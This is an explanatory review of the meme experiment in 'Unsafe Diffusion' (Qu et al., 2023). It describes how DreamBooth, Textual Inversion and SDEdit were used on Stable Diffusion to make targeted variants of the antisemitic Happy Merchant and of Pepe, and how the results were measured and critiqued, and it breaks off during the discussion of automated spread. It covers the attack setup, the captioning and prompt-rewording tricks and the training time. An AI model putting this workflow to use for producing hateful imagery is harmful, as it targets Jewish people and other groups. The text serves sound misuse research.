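# Generating variants of hateful memes with image editing: the experiment in "Unsafe Diffusion" (Qu et al., 2023)

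## The question, the two memes and the collection of real variants

Stable Diffusion is a model that generates images from a written description, or prompt. Its developers released it openly in 2022, so anyone can download it, run it on their own machine and change it. An internet meme is a picture, phrase or joke that many people copy, alter and pass on, and some memes are meant to spread contempt for a group. In *Unsafe Diffusion*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2023) asked whether a malicious user could use Stable Diffusion to turn a known hateful meme into new versions aimed at a person, country or organisation of the user's choice. They concluded that this was possible but far from reliable. DreamBooth worked best of the three image-editing methods they tried, and they counted 24% of the DreamBooth images they inspected as successful.

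The lead author, Yiting Qu, was then a doctoral student at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany. Xinyue Shen, Xinlei He, Michael Backes and Yang Zhang also worked there, and the sixth author, Savvas Zannettou, was at Delft University of Technology. They released the paper in May 2023 and presented it that November at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security in Copenhagen. The first half measures how often four image generators produce unsafe pictures of any kind (14.56% of the time, with prompts mostly picked to provoke them). The second half is the meme experiment, for which the team chose Stable Diffusion because it was popular and had produced unsafe pictures most often. Koltermann's (2023) article about the paper for CISPA's website, *AI image generators as drivers of unsafe images*, is almost entirely about the first half.

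### Happy Merchant and Pepe the Frog

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that fights antisemitism, keeps a public database of hate symbols. The database includes both memes from the experiment, but the ADL treats them quite differently.

ADL's *The Happy Merchant* describes the meme as a drawing of a Jewish man with heavily stereotyped features who rubs his hands in greed. The cartoonist signed as "A. Wyatt Mann", and in 2015 the journalist Joseph Bernstein identified him as Nick Bougas. In *The “Happy Merchant” as an antisemitic hate picture*, a chapter of the collection *Imagery of Hate Online*, the historian Jensen (2025) traces the figure to a 1992 cartoon in the newsletter of the American neo-Nazi Tom Metzger. The cartoon also showed an equally vicious caricature of a Black person and compared both to rats and cockroaches. By 2001 the Jewish figure was circulating online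 on its own. Users of 4chan, an anonymous and barely moderated image board, began to modify it, and by 2012 it had its present name. ADL added the meme to its database in September 2019 and, in the announcement, *“OK” and Other Alt Right Memes and Slogans* (2019), called it by far the most popular antisemitic meme among white supremacists.

Jensen thinks no one could use the drawing innocently. He sorts its visual markers into religious dress and hair (such as the beard), behaviour (the rubbing hands) and the body (the hooked nose, the hump, the bad teeth), and argues that together they make it impossible to see the figure as attractive or trustworthy. He concedes that a viewer who knows nothing of the history might not realise the man is meant to be Jewish, but says they would still see someone ugly and sly. On this view, the image is antisemitic regardless of context, so a machine that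 copies the nose and the posture also copies the antisemitic message.

Pepe the Frog began as a harmless character in Matt Furie's online comic *Boy's Club*, where he first appeared in 2005. Internet users then put him into all kinds of situations, some of them racist or antisemitic. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, the "alt-right", a loose and mostly online network of white supremacists, made him an unofficial mascot, and ADL added him to its hate symbol database that September. Segal (2016), in *Pepe the Frog*, defended the decision on ADL's behalf by pointing out that many hate symbols did not begin as such; the swastika was once a common ornament in American advertising. But Segal also warned against assuming that a person who posts a Pepe is a racist. ADL's database entry, also titled *Pepe the Frog*, states that most uses of the frog have never been bigoted and that only context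 can show whether a particular use is. ADL also joined Furie in a campaign, #SavePepe, to reclaim the character.

Qu and colleagues rely on ADL when they class both memes as hateful. This is reasonable for the Merchant but too broad for Pepe, since ADL considers some Pepes hateful but most not.

### Variants, and where the 150 real ones came from

People were altering these memes by hand and in bulk long before image generators. Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues (2018), in *On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities*, measured the scale of this using 160 million images posted between July 2016 and July 2017 on Twitter, Reddit, the social network Gab and 4chan's politics board, /pol/. They sorted the images from the fringe communities into clusters of near-identical pictures and matched the clusters to entries in Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of memes. On /pol/,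 the Happy Merchant entry matched 124 clusters, second only to Donald Trump with 207. Frog memes of Pepe's family made up 525 clusters across /pol/, Gab and Reddit's The_Donald forum. People also combined the memes. In one picture from the paper, two frogs drawn as the velociraptors from *Jurassic Park* hunt for the Happy Merchant behind a kitchen counter.

*Unsafe Diffusion* studies one kind of altered hateful meme, which it calls a variant. A variant keeps the meme's typical features and merges them with those of a specific entity. The paper's recurring example is the "Mexican Merchant", which has the Happy Merchant's posture and most of his face, plus a sombrero, and so redirects the caricature's insinuations at Mexico. The Happy Merchant is the *target meme*, the one being altered, and Mexico is the *target entity*, the entity that the altered picture is meant to depict. A variant that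 a person made and posted on 4chan is an *original variant*, and one that Stable Diffusion made is a *generated variant*.

The definition treats a variant as hateful because it keeps the features of a hateful original meme. This works for the Happy Merchant, but an image of Pepe the Frog in a sombrero meets the definition whether it is a slur or a joke.

To find original variants among millions of pictures, and later to score the generated ones, Qu's group used CLIP, a model from OpenAI. CLIP has two parts, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers, an *embedding*. OpenAI trained the two parts together on 400 million pictures with accompanying texts, so that a picture and its own text end up with similar lists while a picture and some unrelated text do not. Each list works like an arrow in a space of several hundred dimensions. The usual measure of similarity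 between two arrows *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The value is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Because images and texts share one space, the same formula can compare two images or an image with a phrase.

Embeddings also allow rough arithmetic, which the earlier 4chan study depends on. In *On the Evolution of (Hateful) Memes by Means of Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Qu, He and colleagues (2023) averaged the embeddings of the Happy Merchant and a picture of Donald Trump, then looked for the 4chan image whose embedding was closest to the result. They found a picture that combined the two. This method uses no image generator, so it can only retrieve pictures that people have already made.

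For that study they used the 4.3 million /pol/ images that Zannettou's team had collected. They trained CLIP further on posts from the board, whose slang and in-jokes the original model was unlikely to recognize, and then searched in two ways.

One search started from the Happy Merchant image and selected images whose similarity to it was between 0.85 and 0.91, a range chosen to find related images but exclude copies. After a further filter, this gave 3,321 variants, reported as "3.3K" in the paper's abstract. Three of the authors checked 100 of them by hand and found 22 false positives, including unrelated sketches in a similar pencil style and pictures of Adolf Hitler. At that error rate, the true figure is about 2,600, and many of those are visually identical to one another. That is still a large number of antisemitic images for one board in thirteen months, and all of them date from before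 Stable Diffusion existed.

The other search started from the 30 names that appeared most often in the board's posts in each of four categories: people; countries and other places; nationalities together with religious and political groups; and organisations. After dropping four useless names, the researchers had 116. For each one, they combined the name's embedding (weighted 0.8) with that of the Happy Merchant (0.2), retrieved the two closest images and kept whichever had appeared in more posts. They checked all 116 results by hand and, by their own count, confirmed 75 as real fusions of the meme and the named entity.

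The percentages they give for each category fit only one set of whole numbers: 14 of 29 people, 23 of 30 places, 24 of 30 nationalities and groups, and 12 of 27 organisations. These add up to 73, not 75. The same sum for Pepe comes to 77. These totals match the benchmark that Qu and colleagues use in *Unsafe Diffusion*, which consists of 150 original variants, 73 of the Happy Merchant and 77 of Pepe, each paired with its target entity. So the benchmark is almost certainly the set of confirmed hits from the search by name.

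The human-made variants have two advantages in any comparison with the machine-made ones. Every human-made variant in the benchmark is a success, because the researchers had already discarded the failures. They had also used CLIP to find these pictures, looking for images close to both the meme and the name of the entity, so high CLIP similarity scores would be unsurprising. Nobody had filtered Stable Diffusion's images this way before scoring them.

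The benchmark is also narrower than the figure of 150 suggests. Both halves draw on the same 116 names, some of which overlap ("Mexico" and "Mexican", "Trump" and "Donald"). The names reflect what users of one far-right board were discussing around the 2016 election, such as Hillary Clinton, Bernie Sanders, the EU and Facebook. The collection cannot test whether Stable Diffusion would do as well with less famous targets, which would appear less often in its training data.

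### Why the name of a meme was not enough

Qu and colleagues first tested whether image generators would produce a meme from its name alone, because an attacker who could get the Happy Merchant by typing "Happy Merchant" would hardly need editing methods. They took the names of 20 popular memes from the /pol/ data of Zannettou and colleagues, used each name by itself as a prompt, and made three images per name with each of four generators, 240 in all. The generators were Stable Diffusion, its close relative Latent Diffusion, DALL·E mini, and an open replica of OpenAI's DALL·E 2 that appears in the results as "DALL·E 2". Two of the researchers independently judged whether each image showed the meme in question. Their agreement was very high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.82 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

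DALL·E mini reproduced four of the 20 memes: Pepe the Frog, a related frog named Apu Apustaja, the Feels Guy and Awoo. The other three models, including Stable Diffusion, reproduced none, and no model produced the Happy Merchant.

The result is good evidence that the names did not work as a shortcut in these models, but much weaker evidence about what the models could draw from a fuller description, which this test did not try. Three attempts per name is not many, and a name alone gives a model little information. Taken literally, "happy merchant" describes a cheerful shopkeeper, and a model that has never learned to connect the phrase with the caricature has no basis for drawing anything else. DALL·E mini's one "hateful" success was not very alarming either, since an ordinary Pepe is not a hateful image by ADL's standards.

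Still, the failure explains why the main experiment uses image editing. The user supplies the meme as a picture, so the model doesn't need to recognise its name, and the prompt can describe the target.

Qu and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants every generated picture to keep the features that carry the meme's meaning, such as the Merchant's nose, which they call *image fidelity*, and to visibly show the target entity, which they call *text alignment*. They assume that the attacker has full access to the model and can change its parameters, the numbers learned in training that determine what it draws.

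This assumption is easily met for Stable Diffusion 1.4, the version used in the study, because anyone could download its parameters. It would be a strong assumption for a commercial service, where customers send in words and receive pictures, the parameters stay on the company's servers, and the company can refuse a request. Open release also weakens one obvious defence, which is to block offensive prompts. Qu and colleagues recommend this for online services but accept that it does not work for an open model, where the user controls the software that would do the blocking.

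## How the three editing methods work and how the experiment used them

### From noise to a picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. To train one, engineers add random noise to pictures, sometimes a little and sometimes a lot, and a neural network learns to estimate the noise from the damaged result. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes what it estimates to be noise, step by step, until an image is left. As Lai, Song and colleagues explain in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), this runs from coarse to fine: the broad structure appears first and the details later. Stable Diffusion uses the design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, in which the noise goes into a compressed version of the picture, the *latent*, and a decoder turns the finished latent back into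 pixels. A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers that steer every step. Training makes this error as small as possible:

*E*(*θ*, *c*) = average of | *ε* − *f*(*z*ₜ, *t*, *c*; *θ*) |²

Here *ε* is the added noise, *z*ₜ is the latent at noise level *t*, *c* is the encoded text, *θ* stands for the model's parameters, and *f* is the network's estimate of the noise.

The user can also choose how strongly the text steers. Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans described the standard way of doing this in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). At each step the model estimates the noise once with the text and once without it (∅), and then exaggerates the difference by a factor *s*, the guidance scale:

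*f*(∅) + *s* · (*f*(*c*) − *f*(∅))

At *s* = 1, this is the estimate with the text. A higher value makes the pictures match the text better but vary less, as the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) notes.

### DreamBooth

Stable Diffusion can draw dogs, but no description is detailed enough to make it draw one person's particular dog in a new place. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) solved this with fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a few new examples. The user provides three to five photographs of the dog, each with the label "a [V] dog", where [V] stands for a rare token (a word or fragment of a word that the text encoder handles as one unit). A rare token has little existing meaning to interfere with the new one, and the word "dog" lets the model use what it has already learned about dogs, such as how one looks from behind.

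Training a whole model on five photographs can easily go wrong. The model may start to draw every dog as this dog, or only repeat the poses in the photographs. Ruiz's team therefore has the original model generate a stock of ordinary dogs beforehand, and trains on both sets at once:

minimise over *θ*: *E*(*θ*, "a [V] dog") on the photographs + *λ* · *E*(*θ*, "a dog") on the generated dogs

The number *λ* sets the weight of the second term. In a test with 15 subjects on Imagen, Google's image generator, adding this term raised a measure of the pictures' diversity from 0.371 to 0.391 but slightly lowered their similarity to the subject, from 0.712 to 0.684. The similarity measure, DINO, compares image embeddings much as CLIP does but is better at telling apart two subjects of the same kind.

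Since all the model's parameters can change, DreamBooth should be good at preserving fine details of the subject. It is more likely to fail on the rest of the prompt. Ruiz and colleagues show cases where the requested surroundings did not appear, a backpack changed colour to suit the scene, or the output nearly copied a training photograph. The nearest thing in their paper to a meme variant is a series of crosses between a Chow Chow and other animals, in which the dog's face remains recognisable. This suggests that DreamBooth could be used to merge two things, but these are selected examples, and Ruiz and colleagues warn that some changes are harder than others, depending on what the base model has already learned.

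The noun after the token also affects the result. On five subjects, average DINO similarity was 0.744 with the right noun, 0.454 with a wrong one and 0.303 with none. When the researchers called a backpack a "can", it sometimes came out cylindrical. The right noun is less obvious for a cartoon meme than for a dog.

### Textual Inversion

Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, leave the model alone and look for a new word instead. Before a text encoder does anything else, it replaces each token with an embedding from a fixed list. Gal's team adds one token, *S*\*, and adjusts only its embedding *v* until prompts such as "a photo of *S*\*" lead the frozen model to reconstruct the photographs of the dog:

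*v*\* = the *v* that minimises *E*(*θ*, "a photo of *S*\*"), with *θ* fixed

The result is a single list of numbers that anyone can use in a prompt like an ordinary word. The model loses none of its existing abilities, because nothing in it has changed. But everything particular about the dog has to fit into that one list, and the frozen model must already be able to draw it. Gal and colleagues admit that the method may struggle with precise shapes and capture only the "semantic" essence of a subject. This may be good enough for a dog portrait, but the Happy Merchant caricature depends on exact shapes, above all the nose and the posture, so image fidelity will probably suffer.

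Although textual inversion leaves the model unaltered, the model often fails to follow the rest of the prompt. In *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) show that a prompt for a painting of the learned dog in a santa hat may produce the dog but no hat. They trace the problem to the length of the learned embedding, which is often more than 20, compared with about 0.4 for an ordinary token. The signal that marks the token's position in the sentence almost disappears when it is added to such a long vector. The encoder's layers also make only limited adjustments to each token based on its neighbours, and these barely change the direction of a vector that long. As a result, the new word's representation is little affected by the surrounding words and outweighs them. When Kim's team fixed the length at a normal value and learned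 only the direction, the pictures matched their prompts better and still looked like the subject.

A missing santa hat matters little in a picture of a dog, but a missing hat matters in the "Mexican Merchant" because the hat identifies the target.

### SDEdit

SDEdit involves no training at all. Meng, He and colleagues (2021), in *SDEdit*, take one picture *x*, add noise up to some intermediate level *t*₀, and let the model remove it again:

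*x*(*t*₀) = *x* + *σ*(*t*₀) · *z*, then denoise from *t*₀ down to 0

Here *z* is random noise and *σ*(*t*₀) is the amount of noise. At *t*₀ = 0 the picture is unchanged, and at *t*₀ = 1 almost nothing of it remains. Meng's team used this method to turn rough coloured strokes into realistic photographs without any text. The Stable Diffusion version adds a prompt to the denoising, and *t*₀ is now usually called "strength", as *Differential Diffusion* (2023) notes. Given a photograph of a dog and a description of a fox, it should produce a fox in the same place and in roughly the same colours.

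SDEdit preserves the layout of the original image. Noise destroys fine detail before broad shapes, so the model starts from the old composition and fills in new detail to match the text. The procedure doesn't identify the features that make a particular dog recognisable, and the basic version applies noise at the same strength everywhere. If the user adds enough noise to make room for a hat, the dog's face gets the same amount.

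*InstructPix2Pix* (Brooks, Holynski and Efros, 2022) measured this trade-off for the Stable Diffusion version. As the strength increased, the results matched the requested change better and the original picture less well. Newer editing methods have reduced the trade-off but not removed it, and *Multi-History-Step SDE Inversion for Image Editing with Superior Regional Awareness* (2026) still calls it fundamental.

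### From 150 descriptions to 7,200 images

All three methods need a text that describes the finished picture, not an instruction such as "add a hat". Qu and colleagues used BLIP, an image-captioning model, to describe each of the 150 original variants, then added the name of the target entity. Adding the name was sensible because a general captioning model may mention a hat or a flag but can hardly be relied on to name the politician in a crude cartoon.

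They then applied every description to both memes and generated eight images each time. This gives 2,400 images per method (150 descriptions × 2 memes × 8 images) and 7,200 in all. Only the text specifies the target entity, so DreamBooth and Textual Inversion need to learn each meme just once for all targets.

The captions helped Stable Diffusion by describing variants that people had already designed. Somebody on 4chan had worked out how to make the Merchant look Mexican, and where BLIP mentioned the sombrero, it passed that idea on. The experiment therefore tests whether the model can draw a variant that a person has already thought up, and provides little evidence about whether it could come up with one from the name of a target alone. Captions can also limit a model, because BLIP's are short and may leave out the detail that made the original effective. A person writing descriptions by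 hand could correct this.

Qu et al. also tested how the guidance strength and the wording of the descriptions affected the results. Both affect only image generation, which happens after DreamBooth and Textual Inversion have learned the meme, so these tests cannot show whether either method learned it as well as it could have.

### Weak points in the design

Oddly, the experiment used every description on both memes, so half of all the generated images combine a meme with a description of the other one. Each method produced 1,200 images for the Merchant, 616 of them from the 77 descriptions of Pepe. A description that mentions a frog suits Pepe but not the Merchant, so a bad picture may result from the description rather than the editing method. Many of these mismatched images may also have no human-made counterpart to compare them with.

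Crossing them still has some merit. Someone attacking a new target would have no existing variant of the right meme to describe, so a borrowed description may be the more realistic test. But it is a different test, and an average over both halves combines the results of the two.

The experiment is also smaller than the number of images suggests. Each method produced 2,400 images from 300 combinations of meme and description, with eight images per combination. Those eight differ only by chance, so a description that suits a meme badly can spoil all of them.

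Qu and colleagues compared the methods using common settings, which may have suited one method better than another. Earlier and later work suggests that this could matter a great deal. Ruiz and colleagues found that DreamBooth matched prompts much better than Textual Inversion on Stable Diffusion, with a CLIP similarity of 0.305 against 0.255. *Comparison Reveals Commonality* (2025) scored each method at its best point in training and found the reverse, with 0.277 for DreamBooth and 0.297 for Textual Inversion. DreamBooth stayed ahead on likeness to the subject in both papers, so that advantage looks fairly robust, but its advantage in following the text may depend on how the test is set up.

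Changing a single setting can shift the balance between text score and image similarity. In *Preserve and Personalize* (2025), cutting DreamBooth's learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) by more than half raised its text score from 0.279 to 0.310 and lowered its DINO similarity from 0.603 to 0.571. That gain in text score is about as large as the differences between methods. Gal and colleagues report that Textual Inversion responds similarly to its learning rate. Training length also matters. *DreamBench++* (2024), a benchmark for this kind of personalised image generation, trains Textual Inversion for 3,000 steps and DreamBooth for 250 on the same base model. *ConceptPrism* (2026) likewise compares methods at the number of steps that gives each its best-looking results.

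A fairer comparison would have tuned each method separately on a few descriptions and then tested it on the others. An even better one would have plotted image fidelity against text alignment over a range of settings, as Brooks and colleagues did for SDEdit. A single setting gives only one point on each method's curve, and two methods can rank differently at other points.

Finally, Qu's group tried only one base model, and a different one could have changed how often the editing methods succeeded and which did best. When Ruiz and colleagues ran DreamBooth on Imagen, it reproduced subjects somewhat better than on Stable Diffusion (0.696 against 0.668 on DINO) and followed the text equally well. They attributed this to Imagen being the stronger model. Textual Inversion and SDEdit should depend even more on the base model, because they leave it unchanged and can only produce what it can already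 draw. Researchers have since applied DreamBooth to newer models; *Finer-Personalization Rank* (2025), for instance, tests it on Stable Diffusion 3.

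## What similarity scores and human judges found

### Two scores from CLIP

Qu and colleagues scored every variant in two ways. Image fidelity is the similarity between the variant *x* and the meme it should preserve. They had eight pictures of each meme, *m*₁ to *m*₈, and took the average:

fidelity(*x*) = ⅛ · [cos(*I*(*x*), *I*(*m*₁)) + … + cos(*I*(*x*), *I*(*m*₈))]

Text alignment is the similarity between the variant and the text *p* that describes it, without the special token that stands for the meme:

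alignment(*x*) = cos(*I*(*x*), *T*(*p*))

Here *I* and *T* are the embeddings from CLIP's image and text encoders. Both measures are common in this field. *Diffu-LoRA* (2026), for example, uses them under the names CLIP-I and CLIP-T to test a newer way of personalising Stable Diffusion.

| | Mean image fidelity | Mean text alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Original variants (made by people) | 0.79 | 0.22 |
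| SDEdit | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| DreamBooth | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Textual Inversion | 0.71 | 0.16 |

Qu's team concluded that the generated variants are comparable to the human-made ones. The generated variants' fidelity scores are close to those of the human-made ones, and their text alignment scores are lower, though the team considered them high enough. Whether the conclusion is right depends on what a picture unrelated to the meme or the text would score, which the paper doesn't report.

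Even unrelated images score well above zero. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared each of 5,000 captioned photographs with all the others. Most pairs had nothing in common, yet their average similarity from CLIP's image encoder was 0.47, because CLIP places all images in one narrow cone of its embedding space. A fidelity of 0.73 is therefore less impressive than it looks, and two unrelated cartoons would probably score higher than two unrelated photographs.

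Qu and colleagues had run into this problem in their earlier 4chan study. When they searched for Happy Merchant variants, a large share of the images with a similarity below 0.85 were unrelated. For Pepe, they had to use a range of 0.93 to 0.95. These thresholds come from their retrained CLIP and don't apply to the table above, but they show that the same score can mean different things for different memes. An average over both memes hides this difference.

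Liang's figures also allow a rough estimate of the floor for text alignment, which neither paper gives. Call the average image embedding *x̄* and the average text embedding *ȳ*. In a large sample, the average similarity between two images is |*x̄*|², which is 0.47. For two texts it is |*ȳ*|², which is 0.51. The distance between the two averages is 0.82, so:

0.82² = |*x̄*|² + |*ȳ*|² − 2 *x̄*·*ȳ* = 0.47 + 0.51 − 2 *x̄*·*ȳ*

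This gives *x̄*·*ȳ* ≈ 0.15, which is the average similarity between a picture and a caption each picked at random. The generated variants scored 0.16 to 0.18. The comparison is loose, because this baseline differs between versions of CLIP and memes are not photographs. Still, it suggests that many of the generated images hardly match their descriptions. DreamBooth reached about 0.3 in its inventors' tests on subjects such as dogs and backpacks.

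The human-made variants had another unfair advantage besides their selection with CLIP. BLIP had generated the descriptions from these same pictures, so the pictures should match the text better than anything Stable Diffusion produced from it. There may also be a bias toward the generated images, because Stable Diffusion encodes its prompts with CLIP's text encoder and CLIP also scored the results. For this reason, the team used BLIP's similarity score instead of CLIP's in the first half of the paper. They chose CLIP for the meme experiment because BLIP had generated the descriptions.

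The researchers could easily have set a better baseline by scoring the unaltered meme against each description. If the unaltered Happy Merchant scored 0.16 against a text about a sombrero, for example, a variant that scored 0.17 would be almost no closer to the description than the original.

### The trade-off

Images with higher fidelity to the original meme tended to have lower text alignment. Qu's team sorted the images into five bands by fidelity and plotted the average text alignment in each. At a fidelity of about 0.50, the images from DreamBooth and SDEdit had an alignment of about 0.20. As fidelity increased, alignment fell to around 0.18 for DreamBooth and 0.16 for SDEdit. The team's explanation is that the more a method changes the meme, the less of the original remains. Stronger text guidance improved DreamBooth's alignment at a given fidelity, but the gains soon levelled off.

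Pictures at the low-fidelity end of the plot score around 0.50, about what two random photographs get, so many of them probably don't show the meme any more. They match the text well because the text determined most of what they show.

The human-made variants had the highest averages on both scores. Qu and colleagues infer that an attacker cannot get the best of both at once, which may be true of the three editing methods but isn't true of memes in general. Someone who draws a sombrero on the Merchant leaves the nose and hands alone. The editing methods fall short of this because they don't separate what should change from what should stay.

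### The hand count

The researchers also drew a random sample of 300 from the 7,200 generated images, with 50 for each combination of meme and method. Two of them independently judged whether each image was a success, meaning that it both kept the features of the meme and clearly showed the target entity.

| | Happy Merchant | Pepe the Frog | Both memes | 95% interval for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
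| DreamBooth | 15 of 50 (30%) | 9 of 50 (18%) | 24 of 100 (24%) | 17% to 33% |
| Textual Inversion | 5 of 50 (10%) | 4 of 50 (8%) | 9 of 100 (9%) | 5% to 16% |
| SDEdit | 7 of 50 (14%) | 3 of 50 (6%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 6% to 17% |
| All methods | 27 of 150 (18%) | 16 of 150 (11%) | 43 of 300 (14%) | 11% to 19% |

The paper gives only percentages, but each cell has 50 images, so the counts can be calculated. The total of 43 successful images is consistent with a later result in the paper, in which a safety classifier flagged 44.19% of them (19 of 43).

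The two judges' Fleiss' kappa was 0.85. Kappa compares the share of images on which the judges agreed, *P*ₒ, with the share on which they would have agreed by chance, *P*ₑ:

*κ* = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

The correction for chance agreement matters because most images were failures. Two people who each called a random 14% of the images successful would already agree on about 75% of them. To score 0.85, the judges must have agreed on about 96% of the images and disagreed on about 11. This is very good agreement, but 11 disputed images is not a trivial number compared with 43 successes, and Qu and colleagues do not explain how they settled those cases.

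Kappa also cannot detect a bias that both judges share. Both co-wrote the study and knew the memes well, and they may have known which target each picture was meant to show. Someone looking for Hillary Clinton can easily recognise her in a blond Merchant, but a stranger who sees the picture without a caption might not.

### How much chance there is in these numbers

Qu and colleagues report no margins of error. The intervals in the table are not theirs but come from applying Wilson's formula to their counts. For *k* successes in *n* images, with *p* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, the limits are:

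[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For DreamBooth's 24 out of 100, this gives a range of about 17% to 33%, so a different sample of images could plausibly have produced a rate near either end.

DreamBooth's lead is still hard to attribute to chance. If it were no better than SDEdit, a gap as large as 24 to 10 would occur in only about one in a hundred such samples, and its lead over Textual Inversion is slightly larger. The results show no clear difference between Textual Inversion and SDEdit. The evidence for a difference between the memes is weaker. The Merchant had 27 successes to Pepe's 16 and came out ahead with every method, but chance alone would produce a gap that large in 7% to 10% of samples, depending on the test. Within DreamBooth, the intervals overlap substantially, at 19% to 44% for the Merchant and 10% to 31% for Pepe.

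All of these calculations treat the images as independent, which they were not, because the researchers used each description many times. The repetition within one cell is mild, since 50 images drawn at random from 1,200 would cover about 43 different descriptions. A more serious problem is that the researchers trained DreamBooth and Textual Inversion only once per meme. Fifty Merchant images from one fine-tuned model are good evidence about that model but much weaker evidence about what the next training run would produce. The true uncertainty is therefore wider than the table suggests, by an amount that can't be calculated from the published figures.

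The paper also doesn't report separate success rates for images generated from the other meme's descriptions, which make up about half of the total. If those descriptions worked badly, DreamBooth's success rate with a meme's own descriptions would be higher than the overall 24%.

### Where the scores and the judges disagree

Image fidelity is not much use for finding successful variants, as SDEdit's results show most clearly. SDEdit's mean fidelity of 0.78 is the highest of the three methods and just 0.01 below that of the human-made variants. But the judges accepted only 10% of its images, while every human-made variant in the benchmark had already passed a similar check.

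This is because SDEdit starts from the meme itself and may change very little, so its output still resembles the original. *Diffu-LoRA* warns that a model can score high on fidelity by reproducing its reference images while ignoring the prompt, so scores for fidelity and for following the prompt mean little without each other. The sample pictures in *Unsafe Diffusion* fit this explanation. SDEdit was best at keeping the Happy Merchant's posture but, like Textual Inversion, it barely showed the blond hair or British flag in the prompt. DreamBooth kept the face and showed both the hair and the flag.

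Text alignment does better because it ranks the three methods in the same order as the judges did. But matching the order of only three methods is little evidence, and the gaps in alignment don't match the gaps in success rate. Alignment rises by 0.01 both from Textual Inversion to SDEdit and from SDEdit to DreamBooth, while the success rate rises by 1 percentage point in the first case and 14 in the second. Qu's team had said that the manual inspection would confirm that an alignment of 0.16 to 0.18 was sufficient, but 86% of the inspected images failed.

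This matters for the team's last experiment, which relies on text alignment alone. The researchers suspected that simply adding the target's name to a caption produced clumsy descriptions, so they had ChatGPT rewrite one for the Happy Merchant meme, with Facebook as the target and DreamBooth as the editing method. They generated eight images from each of ChatGPT's 30 rewordings, 240 in all, and another 240 from the original description. At equal levels of fidelity, the images from the reworded descriptions had higher text alignment, and in a few selected examples they look more like Facebook's branding.

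Clearer descriptions plausibly help, but the test covers only one target, and the researchers did not count how many of the 240 images succeeded. Text alignment also compares each image with the text that produced it, so when ChatGPT rewrites the text, both the images and the text they are scored against change. A sentence that focuses on Facebook's logo and colours might match even the old images better. Scoring both sets of images against the same sentence would have removed this doubt.

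The same problem weakens another of the team's findings, that the target's name alone gave the lowest alignment of the three kinds of description they tried, because a single word may be a poor match for any picture. Still, their interpretation, that a name alone gives the model too little information about what to draw, makes sense and fits the failure of the meme names in the first test.

### Were the images realistic?

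Qu and colleagues claim that an attacker can "easily generate realistic hateful meme variants", and that the results are comparable to real ones, including in image resolution and in the metaphor they convey. "Realistic" is an odd word for a crude cartoon, but it presumably means that a viewer would think a person had made the picture.

The abstract of "Unsafe Diffusion" calls the successful DreamBooth images comparable to real variants. This may well be true, but nobody tested it, and the paper gives no scores for the successful images alone. Its evidence consists of average CLIP scores and sample pictures. The averages cover all the images, about six in seven of which were failures. The researchers picked the samples because they showed the content of the prompt as well as possible, so they prove that good results exist but don't show what a typical image looks like.

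Even then, CLIP would be a weak measure of realism. *Does FLUX Already Know How to Perform Physically Plausible Image Composition?* (2025), a study of inserting objects into photographs, found that CLIP's image similarity correlated poorly with what people preferred. Less realistic and less consistent pictures often scored higher, because the measure responds to what a picture shows and largely ignores lighting, shadows and reflections. Lighting hardly matters in a line drawing, but a smeared hand or a garbled word does, and CLIP may overlook those too. CLIP can detect large differences between methods, though it was never meant to establish that a picture could pass for human work. When DreamBooth's original tests compared it with Textual Inversion, the method people preferred also had the higher CLIP score.

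Qu's team did the judging themselves instead of using outside annotators, and acknowledged that this might introduce bias. They did not want to expose third parties to offensive images, and they thought the task needed knowledge that untrained crowdworkers lack. These reasons are sound and probably sufficient for the success count, but they leave the claim about realism unsupported. The obvious test of that claim would be to mix successful generated variants with human-made ones and ask people who know the memes to tell them apart.

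### Success is not hatefulness

The judges checked whether each picture showed the meme and the target, but did not record whether it was hateful. For the Happy Merchant, this omission hardly matters if Jensen is right that the caricature is antisemitic in any context. The success rate may even understate how many of the pictures are hateful, because a nearly unchanged Merchant from SDEdit is still antisemitic but counts as a failure because the target is missing.

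For Pepe, the error is in the opposite direction, because a harmless picture of the frog, such as the paper's example with a British flag behind it, would count as a success. None of the 16 Pepe successes is known to be hateful, so the count supports a firm conclusion about hateful images only for the Merchant, where 27 of 150 images were successes.

*AnimalFarm* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study co-written by Qu, examined hateful pictures in which animals or toy characters stand in for groups of people. At least two of five trained annotators judged directly whether each image was hateful, named the group it attacked and gave their reasons. The hateful content had to be recognisable in the image itself. The annotators agreed 96.0% of the time, but they labelled 95.9% of the images hateful, so they would have agreed on about 92% by chance.

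Chu and colleagues had image models edit hateful pictures, replacing the people with animals but keeping the scene. Annotators judged 89.1% of the results hateful. This matters for the 2023 definition of a variant because it suggests that an edited picture usually keeps the message of its source, but that someone has to look at the picture to be sure.

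## Automated spread: the study's argument and later observation

Qu and colleagues argue that image generators could enlarge hate campaigns because they save time and require little skill. People had previously made most Happy Merchant variants by hand, with software such as Photoshop. The team used DreamBooth to fine-tune Stable Diffusion on the meme in about 15 minutes, and the model could then produce any number of pictures. The user only had to write prompts and pick out the good results.

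### How much work automation saves

The team ran the 15-minute training on an NVIDIA DGX-A100, a data-centre server with eight graphics processors, and did not state how many they used. A home computer would take longer, but a user has to fine-tune the model only once per meme, so even a few hours would not weaken the argument much.

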